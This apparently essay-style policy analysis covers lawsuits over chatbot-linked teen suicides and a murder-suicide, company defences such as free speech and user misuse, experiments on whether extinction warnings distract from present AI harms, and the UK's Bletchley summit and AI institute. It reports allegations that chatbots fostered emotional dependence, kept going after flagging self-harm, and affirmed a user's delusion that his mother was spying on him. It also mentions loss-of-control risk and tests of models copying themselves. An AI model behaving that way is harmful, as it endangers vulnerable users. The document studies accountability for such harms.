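In a declaration for the case, Gebru quoted another line from the paper, that "applications that aim to believably mimic humans bring risk of extreme harms". Like the 22-word extinction statement, this line predicts harm from a technology and doesn't mention a company. Gebru is a prominent critic of extinction warnings, but her own warning was also about the future when she wrote it. It became useful for accountability when a plaintiff could connect it to a particular company and death. A warning that doesn't mention the builders can therefore still be used against them later, if someone can show that they received it.

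### Chatbot output as protected speech

Character Technologies' most ambitious defence relied on the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction. Courthouse News reports that the company compared the case to lawsuits that blamed suicides on Dungeons & Dragons and Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution". The company's lawyer wrote that Garcia's suit would violate the public's right to receive protected speech and that "the medium makes no difference".

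Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of the young men it barred from buying her beer. But she was "not prepared" to hold at this stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She wrote that the company had to explain how chatbots resemble games and social media, not just say that they do. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked whether a human has made an expressive choice when a platform leaves the choice to an AI.

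Courthouse News reported that Conway had said the company's language models "are not speech", but she did not go that far. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), a post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, emphasises the words "at this stage" and suggests that the company's lawyers would have read them as an invitation to try again. The free-speech group FIRE wanted a higher court to intervene. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) calls Conway's analysis cursory and warns that early rulings on a new medium can become the default for decades.

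Garcia's lawyers argued that the chatbot's output could not be speech because nobody had intended it. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* quotes their description of language models as "machines without sentience or cognition". The company answered that the words were "pure speech" and that a court therefore did not need to look for an intention behind them.

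EFF, a digital rights organisation, offered a version of the speech defence that acknowledges people's role in what a chatbot says. It argued that anyone who sees a chatbot as a talking robot, including a judge, may overlook the human choices behind its words. Critics of external framing make a similar point, but EFF uses it to argue for protecting the output. A company would find this argument awkward, because the more it claims a chatbot's words as its own expression, the harder it becomes to treat what the chatbot told a child as something that merely happened on its service. Character Technologies based its defence on the listeners' rights, so it did not have to claim the words.

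### Raine v. OpenAI and the misuse defence

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a San Francisco state court in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it about his suicidal thoughts. Like Garcia, his parents allege a defective product, negligence and failure to warn. They say OpenAI designed the model to foster emotional dependence and cut its safety testing to about a week to launch ahead of Google. They also say OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of Adam's messages for self-harm while the conversations continued.

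OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025 and blamed misuse of ChatGPT. It said its terms barred anyone under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred everyone from using it for self-harm. It also said ChatGPT had urged Adam more than a hundred times to seek help.

The first part of this defence is that the victim was the cause. In the research on blame leakage, some mock jurors likewise shifted the AI's share of the fault to the victim. This argument is not strong by itself, because manufacturers are generally expected under American product law to plan for foreseeable misuse, and it is easy to foresee that a teenager will ignore the terms of use. The second part deserves more weight because it concerns what the product did, but a jury would have to compare those referrals with everything else ChatGPT told him.

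A misuse defence is weaker still when the person who died was not the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued OpenAI in a California state court, and his estate sued in federal court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the federal case as a duplicate. He reasoned that whether the chatbot's design caused Adams's death is a separate question from whether it caused Soelberg's, but he did not decide either question.

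### How organisations resist

Character Technologies and OpenAI are not unusual in looking for a cause elsewhere. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, examined 43 disputes in which people made demands of those responsible for an AI system. They searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "lawsuit", "petition" and "strike", and added cases from two earlier studies and the press. From the resulting 87 candidates, they kept those in which identifiable people had demanded something specific from an identifiable organisation, which ruled out manifestos and scholarly criticism. One researcher coded every case, and two others each independently coded half. They disagreed about 12 cases, mainly because the second coder had found more evidence, and resolved these together.

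Pi and colleagues use Bovens's definition of accountability, treating the organisation as the actor and the people who complain as the forum it answers to. They identify six ways organisations resist accountability, one of which is to deny responsibility by blaming either other actors or the AI. Job applicants accused the software company Workday of supplying screening tools that discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it only provided software and that employers made the hiring decisions. A court rejected that argument, though the case remains unresolved. When a customer complained that Air Canada's chatbot had given misleading information about a fare, the airline claimed that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions". The customer still received compensation.

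Pi and colleagues also count Character.AI's speech defence as blaming the AI, arguing that it treats the chatbot as a human speaker. The court papers don't really support this. The company relied on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, and Conway noted separately that a chatbot is not a person with rights of its own. Air Canada is a much better example of a company blaming its AI.

Workday and Air Canada both placed the cause outside the company without predicting catastrophe, and Air Canada did so in a dispute over the price of a ticket. Companies therefore don't need doomsday language to do this, although it could make their argument more persuasive. Pi and colleagues cannot settle whether it does, because they chose cases for their variety and relied on public sources. They show that organisations resist in these ways in many settings, but not how often they do so or which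 wording works best.

One of the cases Pi and colleagues discuss does involve a catastrophic warning, the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause. It had famous supporters and wide publicity but achieved very little. They say this was because the harms had not yet happened, so people disputed who would be responsible for them, and because the demand threatened the industry's commercial plans. They give the same explanation for two campaigns that had nothing to do with extinction, one against facial recognition in the São Paulo metro and the other by Google employees against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, so the pause letter probably failed for reasons other than its apocalyptic tone.

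### What a death and a court add

A named victim gives somebody the right to sue. Garcia could identify a particular loss, the product involved and the decisions its makers had made, and the defendants had to respond to each allegation. Someone who warns of extinction has no comparable injury to sue over, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. A lawsuit can therefore punish a smaller failure that leads toward extinction, but not extinction itself.

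Lawsuits also allow discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Outside investigations, by contrast, usually depend on the company's cooperation. OpenAI, for example, chose which weeks of the Hugging Face incident METR and Redwood could examine. Shazeer had handed over about 430 documents by August 2025 and then gave a deposition. The family's lawyers used this evidence to argue that he had been chief executive, chairman, sole director and majority shareholder, and that he had personally negotiated the deal with Google. They also obtained a message that Sewell wrote minutes before he died.

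Garcia told the Senate that she had not been allowed to read that message, because Character Technologies claimed her son's last words as a trade secret. The message is blacked out in the public copies of the filings, as is the amount Shazeer made from the Google deal. Pi and colleagues found the same tactic in Idaho, where the state claimed that its formula for setting disabled people's Medicaid budgets was a trade secret. People who won a settlement over the formula in 2017 were still waiting for the full reform in 2026.

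Shazeer also argued that a Florida court had no authority over him because he had never lived or done business there. Garcia's lawyers answered that he had controlled the company so completely that its dealings in Florida were his own. Shazeer's lawyers replied that a corporation exists to limit its owners' liability, and that founding one to avoid another company's safety rules would not be the kind of misconduct that lets a court set that limit aside. The dispute was over whether he had to answer personally for the company. Everyone knew who ran it, so this was not an accountability sink in Davies's sense.

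In January 2026, before any jury had decided the case, the company, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and four other families, as Duffy (2026) reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health*. Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* quotes the Florida filing, which describes a "mediated settlement in principle" that still needed the court's approval. The terms are secret, according to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide linked to Character.AI*, so the defendants accepted some consequence, but the public does not know how large it was. The settlement also meant they would not have to explain themselves at a trial, which is part of accountability, and it left open whether a chatbot's words are protected speech.

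The suit against OpenAI over Suzanne Adams's death is now grouped with a dozen others in California's state courts, and Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reports that a Canadian mother filed another there in June 2026. It is unclear how far the Raines' case has progressed. Eight states, including Arizona, Iowa and Montana, sued the company on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) write in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states' complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, and that many of the accusations repeat those the states had brought against Meta. Front-page coverage of extinction a month earlier evidently did not stop the states from suing, though they might have sued sooner or asked for more without it.

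### The care that was allegedly missing

Most of the steps the families say the companies failed to take are ones that responsible AI guidance recommends. Garcia asked Congress to require age checks, safety testing and crisis protocols (set procedures for when a user is in danger). A lawsuit can turn such recommendations into a standard of care, because a jury may ask whether a reasonable company would have released the product without following them.

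Both cases involve testing before release. The Raines say that OpenAI rushed its tests. Garcia says that Google's review kept LaMDA from the public, but that the engineers then left and released a similar product through a company the review did not cover. If she is right, Google's voluntary review protected people only while the developers worked there.

Age checks weaken the misuse defence because a company that checks has to act on what it learns. A company that bans children in its terms without checking ages can blame the child afterwards. Character.AI announced in autumn 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. Pi and colleagues attribute the change to press coverage and pressure from regulators, and note that it came before any of the families' cases had ended. They add that the company could introduce age verification fairly quickly, whereas the pause letter had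 asked companies to stop their main work.

The Raines' allegations most resemble the Hugging Face incident in the handling of escalation to a person. In both, OpenAI's software allegedly detected the danger, but the activity continued. Flagging a message protects people only if someone has the job of reading the flag and the authority to end the conversation. Naming that person in advance would also give a court someone to question.

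## Experiments on whether extinction headlines distract from present harms

Families who sue over a chatbot need journalists, regulators and jurors to care about harm that has already happened. According to the distraction claim, warnings of extinction draw some of that concern away. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, made an early version of this argument two weeks before the 22-word extinction statement was released. They asked people to recognise when "sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to concentrate on today's problems, which experts had been warning about for years.

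The editors of the journal *Nature* took the same side that June, telling readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". According to Swoboda and colleagues, one reason the editors gave was that such talk encourages countries to race one another to develop AI. The philosopher Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, quotes the editors comparing it to "a magician's sleight of hand", which they thought benefited technology firms.

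Not all senior people in the industry seem to see that advantage. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, said that current problems with AI deserve full attention. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, and three co-writers made the most detailed case for the distraction claim in the Noema essay.

### The argument from limited attention

The Noema essay explains how the distraction would happen. Governments pass only so many laws in a year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose between them. People also take cues from one another about what matters, so a whole society tends to focus on the same problems. Extinction has an unfair advantage because the possible loss is so large that it outranks every other problem, however unlikely extinction is. Müller and Spielkamp made much the same argument against longtermism. The essay compares this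 reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad.

Some rules that reduce one harm can also worsen others. Limiting the open release of AI models might keep a dangerous system from spreading, but it could make models harder for outsiders to inspect and protect the largest companies from competition. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* makes a narrower argument than its title suggests. It argues that some research on extinction should continue, and predicts that work on manipulative AI systems will help people soon. It objects to making extinction from AI a "global priority", the phrase used in the 2023 statement.

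The Noema writers point out that a large meteor could also end humanity, yet governments spend little on deflecting one because a strike is unlikely and other problems are more pressing. Tegmark used an asteroid to argue the opposite. The disagreement is about probability, since the astronomers in his story saw a serious chance of a strike, while the Noema writers had in mind a very improbable one.

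The essay's weakest claim is that attention to extinction can harm work on present problems but not the other way round. If a legislature can pass only so many laws in a year, a law on age checks for chatbots also takes time that could go to extinction risk.

### Shared causes and small probabilities

In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023), doctoral students who had helped draft the extinction statement and collect signatures, replied to its critics. They said most signatories were academics with no job in industry, which counts against the idea that the statement was a company trick.

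Their main argument is that present and future harms have common causes. One is that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably do what their designers intend. An American health system, for example, used an algorithm to direct care to the patients who needed it most. The algorithm estimated need from past spending, so it discriminated against Black patients, on whom less had been spent. Another cause is competition combined with weak accountability. The Dutch tax authority replaced human judgement with automated risk profiles for efficiency, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty.

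Brauner and Chan propose four remedies that would help with both kinds of harm: public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control of critical decisions, and more money for safety relative to capability. They concede that the work sometimes differs. An auditor who tests a face-recognition system for bias uses different methods from one who checks whether a model can copy itself to another computer. Because the two kinds of harm have common causes, people can work on both together, but a small audit office still has to decide how to divide its staff's time between them.

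Price also objects to the editorial on the grounds that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, warned of a catastrophe six months before the launch. The day before it, they argued for hours that it was too cold for the seals to work. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their recommendation, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

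The shuttle carried seven people. Price suggests that for a technology that might kill eight billion, the tolerable risk should be no higher than that of a serious accident on a commercial flight, which he puts very roughly at 1 in 10 million. So anyone who dismisses the danger has to be extremely sure of being right. He doubts that the editors of *Nature* had the expertise to be that sure, especially when the people they dismissed included Stuart Russell.

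Price answers two objections. The first is that nobody can measure the probability of extinction from AI. He replies that risk managers often have to rely on experts' rough judgements, as they did with the shuttle. The second is that if tiny probabilities matter, someone could block any project by inventing a sufficiently terrible outcome. He replies that experts' estimates of the probability of an AI disaster are far from tiny. His argument therefore depends on the estimates that Müller and Spielkamp reject as personal judgements.

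His rule is for deciding when to assess a risk, not how high to rank it, so it conflicts less with the Noema essay than it seems to. A 1 in 10 million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths, not counting future generations. That would justify a serious investigation, but hardly a ranking alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The risk would rank much higher at the 10 percent chance that many researchers report.

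Price also points out that after the Challenger disaster, everyone knew which institutions should have listened to the engineers. No such institution existed for AI when he wrote, so he thinks the duty falls for now on anyone with influence over the debate, including scientific journals. But none of this is evidence on whether extinction warnings displace concern about present harms. Price thinks society should deal with both extinction risk and present harms, and his critics could agree but still fear that society won't do so.

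### Three experiments with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim on newspaper readers. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024 and registered their hypotheses in advance. They recruited 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice, and each sample was balanced for gender and political ideology.

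One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about present dangers such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

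Participants then rated catastrophic outcomes, present harms and benefits. In the first study, they judged how likely AI was to cause each outcome "or be capable of causing" it. Hoes and Gilardi later thought this question mixed different things, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third study used all three questions. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the ratings.

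| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | p | p after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
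| AI's capability to cause present harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause present harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

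The last column matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses. Even if headlines had no effect, we would expect three or four of 69 tests to pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance, and the correction accounts for that.

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, though the evidence is weaker on the ten-point scale. If the headlines had distracted these readers from present harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. Nine of the ten changes in the table are increases, including six of the seven that concern present harm. Most of those increases are too small to distinguish from zero.

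The exception is the impact of present harm in the second study, which readers of the extinction headlines rated 0.42 points lower than the control group did. After correction, that result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, so critics could fairly call it a hint of distraction. The drop did not recur in the third study, which was larger. Hoes and Gilardi report p-values instead of intervals, but readers can use them to calculate approximate 95 percent intervals, the ranges of true values that fit the data reasonably well. In the third study, the interval runs from about −0.2 to +0.4 for impact and from about −0.2 to +0.3 for likelihood. Any loss of concern about present harm was therefore probably no more than a fifth of a point out of ten.

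The fall of 0.42 lies outside that range, so the two results seem inconsistent. Half the participants in the second study were British, and each participant rated one statement of each type, whereas those in the third study rated every statement. Either difference might explain the gap. Even a simple average of the two results gives a fall of only about 0.16 points.

In every group of the third study, including the one that had just read about extinction, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and that present harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally. These equal ratings are strange if participants were comparing lost jobs with the end of humanity, but a scale that stops at ten leaves little room to express the difference. The ratings are also a problem for Price, whose rule works only if people give more weight to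 a larger harm.

Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, but no outside team seems to have published a replication or a formal reply. A LessWrong post about the study is titled *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, meaning that worries about different AI risks usually rise together. The increases in the first study fit that description, but the third study gives it little support, so the safer conclusion is that the headlines left concern about present harm roughly unchanged.

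### Beyond one reader and five headlines

The argument from limited attention is about choices, but the ratings did not require participants to choose, since they could give both extinction and bias a nine. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank the risks, rate the importance of other social problems and sign a petition. These tasks come closer to a real trade-off, but Hoes and Gilardi focus on the three ratings in their article.

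Each participant also read alone and answered once, whereas the Noema writers expect distraction to come partly from people copying one another's priorities over time. Nor can reading five headlines reproduce the effect of three years of front-page coverage. In the University of Zurich's press release about the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Her wording fits the evidence better than the study's title, which states without qualification that such narratives do not distract.

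Some distraction would also happen before a reader sees anything. If an editor drops an article on biased hiring software to make room for one on extinction, readers lose the chance to learn about the software, and an experiment that supplies the headlines cannot detect the loss. It would also miss a foundation turning down a grant or a minister changing a meeting's agenda for the same reason. Freire and colleagues think the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. They contrast the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. The Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 is a better place to look for that kind of displacement.

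### Which warnings people respond to

Extinction warnings may distract the public less than either side assumes. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have never produced sustained public engagement. They believe the danger is real and want a movement to demand regulation, so they have no reason to play down the danger. They offer three psychological explanations: people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate compounding growth, and pay more attention to things they can relate to their own lives. They admit that they have no direct evidence that any of these applies to AI.

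Trippenbach and colleagues draw their evidence on public interest partly from Google search data. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked at a very low level around the statement of May 2023. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far higher in August 2025, when news of Adam Raine's death spread, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. Google's graphs show searches relative to the highest point, so a large spike makes everything before it look close to zero. The data also end in September 2025, a year before Coxon's resignation put extinction back on the front pages. Searches for "AI extinction" had a smaller peak in August 2025 as well, which the researchers attribute to the news about suicide. This bears on the distraction claim because, at least in that month, interest in a present harm and interest in extinction rose together.

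An experiment in October 2025 tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the ones in each set that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did badly, with existential risk last.

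The paper's summary reports that existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came last or second-last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Each theme also had only three messages, which is very few. One unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health, and without it the theme would have scored around zero, in the middle of the scale. The forced choices measured only which message people preferred, and nobody had to sign anything. A warning of extinction could persuade many people to sign a petition and still come last because a message about jobs would persuade more.

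The moderate score for weapons of mass destruction suggests that people do not ignore a risk just because it is catastrophic. They may respond better to a catastrophe they can picture, with a weapon and someone who might use it. If so, messages that show human causes more clearly would also be more persuasive, though the test did not compare wordings to check this.

Other research finds that people react to warnings of catastrophe when they spend some time on them. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson reports a pilot study of 100 people who spent an average of three minutes on educational material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79 percent said they were more concerned, and 80 percent said they were more in favour of federal regulation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk and discussion at Harvard, where the audience's median estimate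 of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 percent. People who already knew the subject well changed their minds least.

Neither result is strong evidence about the wider public. Wilson asked people whether their views had changed, which encourages them to say yes, and the Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject and started at 50 percent. Both studies also measured opinion straight after the material, when its effect should be strongest. Their results are compatible with those of Trippenbach and colleagues, because someone can become more worried about extinction and still do nothing about it.

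A 2026 forum post, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, claims that concern has collapsed. It cites the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, as reporting that the share of people worried about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. Yet Trippenbach and colleagues write that this concern has held steady at around 60 percent in various polls. The two figures may come from different questions, and until someone compares the wording, the fall is poor evidence that extinction warnings have backfired.

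The same post also compares two campaigns. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. A petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The numbers are not comparable, because signing a petition takes much less effort than travelling to a protest. But the residents had the advantage of knowing which building they opposed and who could refuse permission for it.

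People worried about present harms do not always hold someone else responsible for them. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people worried about losing their jobs to AI but rarely saw this as political. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. Participants also described technological change in general as something that happens to them. Critics blame this attitude on talk of doomsday, but here it appeared in people thinking about their own work.

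Stories about individuals can have the same weakness. People generally respond more strongly to one identifiable victim than to statistics about many, which helps explain the interest in Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of a tool that helps people write stories about how a policy risk could affect their own lives, warns that "the personal could overshadow the political". It cites earlier research in which stories that focused too much on a single case failed to change attitudes towards the system behind it. Such stories work best when they stay connected to credible and typical causes. If an article about Adam Raine covers only his conversations with ChatGPT, parents may conclude that the remedy is to watch their children more closely. Covering the allegedly shortened safety tests as well gives readers a decision to question.

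Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about present harms will lead to audits, liability and safety testing that also reduce catastrophic risk, but they acknowledge that it might stop at parental controls. That possibility contradicts the Noema essay's claim that only talk of extinction can distract. Trippenbach and colleagues also write that elites and institutions mostly decide policy when the public cares little about an issue. The critics could therefore still be right about distraction, because extinction warnings that fail to move the public could change what ministers and officials work on.

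## The Bletchley Park summit and the UK's AI institute

On 1 and 2 November 2023, about 150 politicians, executives, academics and campaigners met at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could test only what newspaper readers think, but the summit and the institute that came out of it show what a government chose to work on when limited time or a fixed budget forced it to leave something out.

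### Two days on frontier AI

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event, limited the summit to the most capable general-purpose models and two kinds of risk: misuse, such as help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control. Ministers left out misinformation, discrimination and mass automation. They denied playing these down and said other bodies were already dealing with them. One of those bodies, the Council of Europe, was negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

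Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had explained the choice in a speech a week earlier. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* reports him as saying that people did not need to be "losing sleep over" existential risk, but that the consequences would be incredibly serious if it materialised. This reasoning, which helped to set the government's agenda, lets the size of a loss make up for doubts about its probability. Both the Noema essay and AlgorithmWatch's position paper, by Michele Loi with Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp, object to such reasoning.

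Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and leans towards the camp that fears extinction, counted four roundtables on risk at the summit, three on subjects related to existential risk and one on democracy, human rights, fairness and equality. He considered this some, though weak, evidence that existential risk was crowding out other concerns, because an international meeting will naturally choose dangers that cross borders, just as an environmental summit might discuss climate change and leave litter to local councils. That comparison is a little too kind to the organisers, since biased systems can cross borders too when companies sell them in many countries.

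Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners told Sunak in an open letter that he had marginalised the people AI affects most. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes the letter, which Connected by Data, the Open Rights Group and the TUC (the federation of British trade unions) coordinated. The signatories called the summit "a closed door event, overly focused on speculation" about systems whose makers wanted to shape the rules. Their examples of present harm included losing a job because of an algorithm and being unfairly profiled for a loan because of a postcode. They also argued that dealing with such problems would lay the foundations for managing future risks.

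Some civil-society groups did attend, and the government had held a roundtable and several public events beforehand. It had planned for only about 100 participants, which explains why most of the signatories could not be there, but not how it divided the places between companies and unions.

The summit is evidence of a trade-off over those two days. It doesn't show that discrimination lost a place it would otherwise have had, because Sunak might not have held a summit at all without the alarm about frontier AI. A more likely example of displacement, mentioned briefly in Computer Weekly, is that the government quietly disbanded the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in early September 2023. That same year, it put £100 million into a taskforce on frontier AI. The timing suggests a link, but the article doesn't explain why the board was disbanded.

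### What governments and companies promised

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. They called fairness, privacy and the reduction of bias "critically important" and urgent, but used "especially urgent" only for understanding the risks of frontier AI, which they said could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They wrote that developers of such systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe. So unlike the 22-word extinction statement, the declaration names somebody who has to act, though it only encourages developers to be transparent and accountable.

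On the second day, ten of the countries, the EU and ten companies or company divisions agreed to work together on testing new models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI among them. The tests were to cover societal risks as well as national security. The agreement was not legally binding, though several participants said governments would eventually have to put the companies' voluntary promises into law.

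### From safety to security

Sunak's government turned its taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute and promised to continue its 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, if the need remained. In the foreword to *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, rejected the external framing much as its critics would. She wrote that AI is "not a natural phenomenon that is happening to us", but something people make and have the power to direct.

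The institute's early remit also went well beyond extinction. It had four priorities for evaluating models: abilities that could help an attacker, societal impacts, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Under societal impacts, its staff would look for privacy harms, biased outputs, systemic discrimination and psychological effects, partly by studying systems already in use. In the year when extinction first became front-page news, ministers gave some of the work on present harms to a body they had founded because of frontier risk, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the distraction claim. However, the founding paper doesn't give each priority's share of the budget.

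On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government that followed Sunak's, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study how AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons, attack computer systems, commit fraud and sexually abuse children. A new team would work with the Home Office to research criminal misuse.

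Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Neither remark fits the founding paper, which made societal impacts one of four priorities, so either the institute had done little of that work or it was about to stop. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, as saying it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for those harms. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance.

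The government dropped harms that employers, lenders and public bodies can cause when they use AI, and kept those that criminals and hostile states cause. This was not a shift from present harms to future ones, because fraud and child abuse are happening now. Both examples from the open letter, the lost job and the loan, are among the harms it dropped. In those cases the person harmed usually knows which organisation to complain to, so the change took the institute's expertise away from the disputes where it is most practicable to hold someone accountable.

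### Why the government dropped bias

Kyle's announcement doesn't mention loss of control, which one would expect it to emphasise if fear of extinction had caused the change. It refers repeatedly to economic growth and national security. Kyle made the announcement at the Munich Security Conference, together with an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* notes that in the same week the UK declined to sign a statement on open, inclusive and ethical AI at a summit in Paris. Fortune (2025) described Kyle's remarks as very similar to the American call to avoid being risk-averse about AI.

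The government also referred to freedom of speech, which was not among the founding paper's priorities, so it was partly giving up work it had never announced. That looks more like a political signal than a judgement about which risks are most serious.

Concern about existential risk may still have contributed to the narrowing of the institute's work. Kyle ended his letter by warning that danger could come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, and cited the international safety report led by Bengio. The institute therefore kept loss of control as a concern but dropped discrimination. Kyle also wanted it to concentrate on "the most serious risks". When officials rank harms by severity, a biased hiring tool will rank below a chemical weapon, just as it would rank below extinction. Security and growth policy probably caused the narrowing, and the 2023 decision to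 build the institute around frontier models probably made bias easier to drop.

### What the institute can compel

The institute can't require a company to hand over a model. Its founding paper says it is not a regulator, depends on voluntary access and takes no responsibility for decisions to release a model.

Anthropic reportedly used that freedom in September 2026. On 1 September it released Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, to approved partners. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic declined to submit the model to the institute for testing first, although it gave access to similar American organisations. The institute had tested every previous Anthropic model before release. Ruberry (2026) also reported the refusal in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency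 concerns*. Anthropic did not answer ITPro's request for an explanation, and British officials worried about growing protectionism among American companies. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By 25 September, Kelly (2026) was reporting in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute might not get either company's next models.

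By Bovens's definition, the institute is a weak forum. It can question a developer and publish what it finds, but a developer that refuses to take part faces no legal penalty. This weakness comes from the Sunak government's choice of testing over regulation, not from talk of doomsday. Sunak had told the public that catastrophe was possible, but he had also asked how anyone could write sensible laws for a technology they did not yet fully understand.

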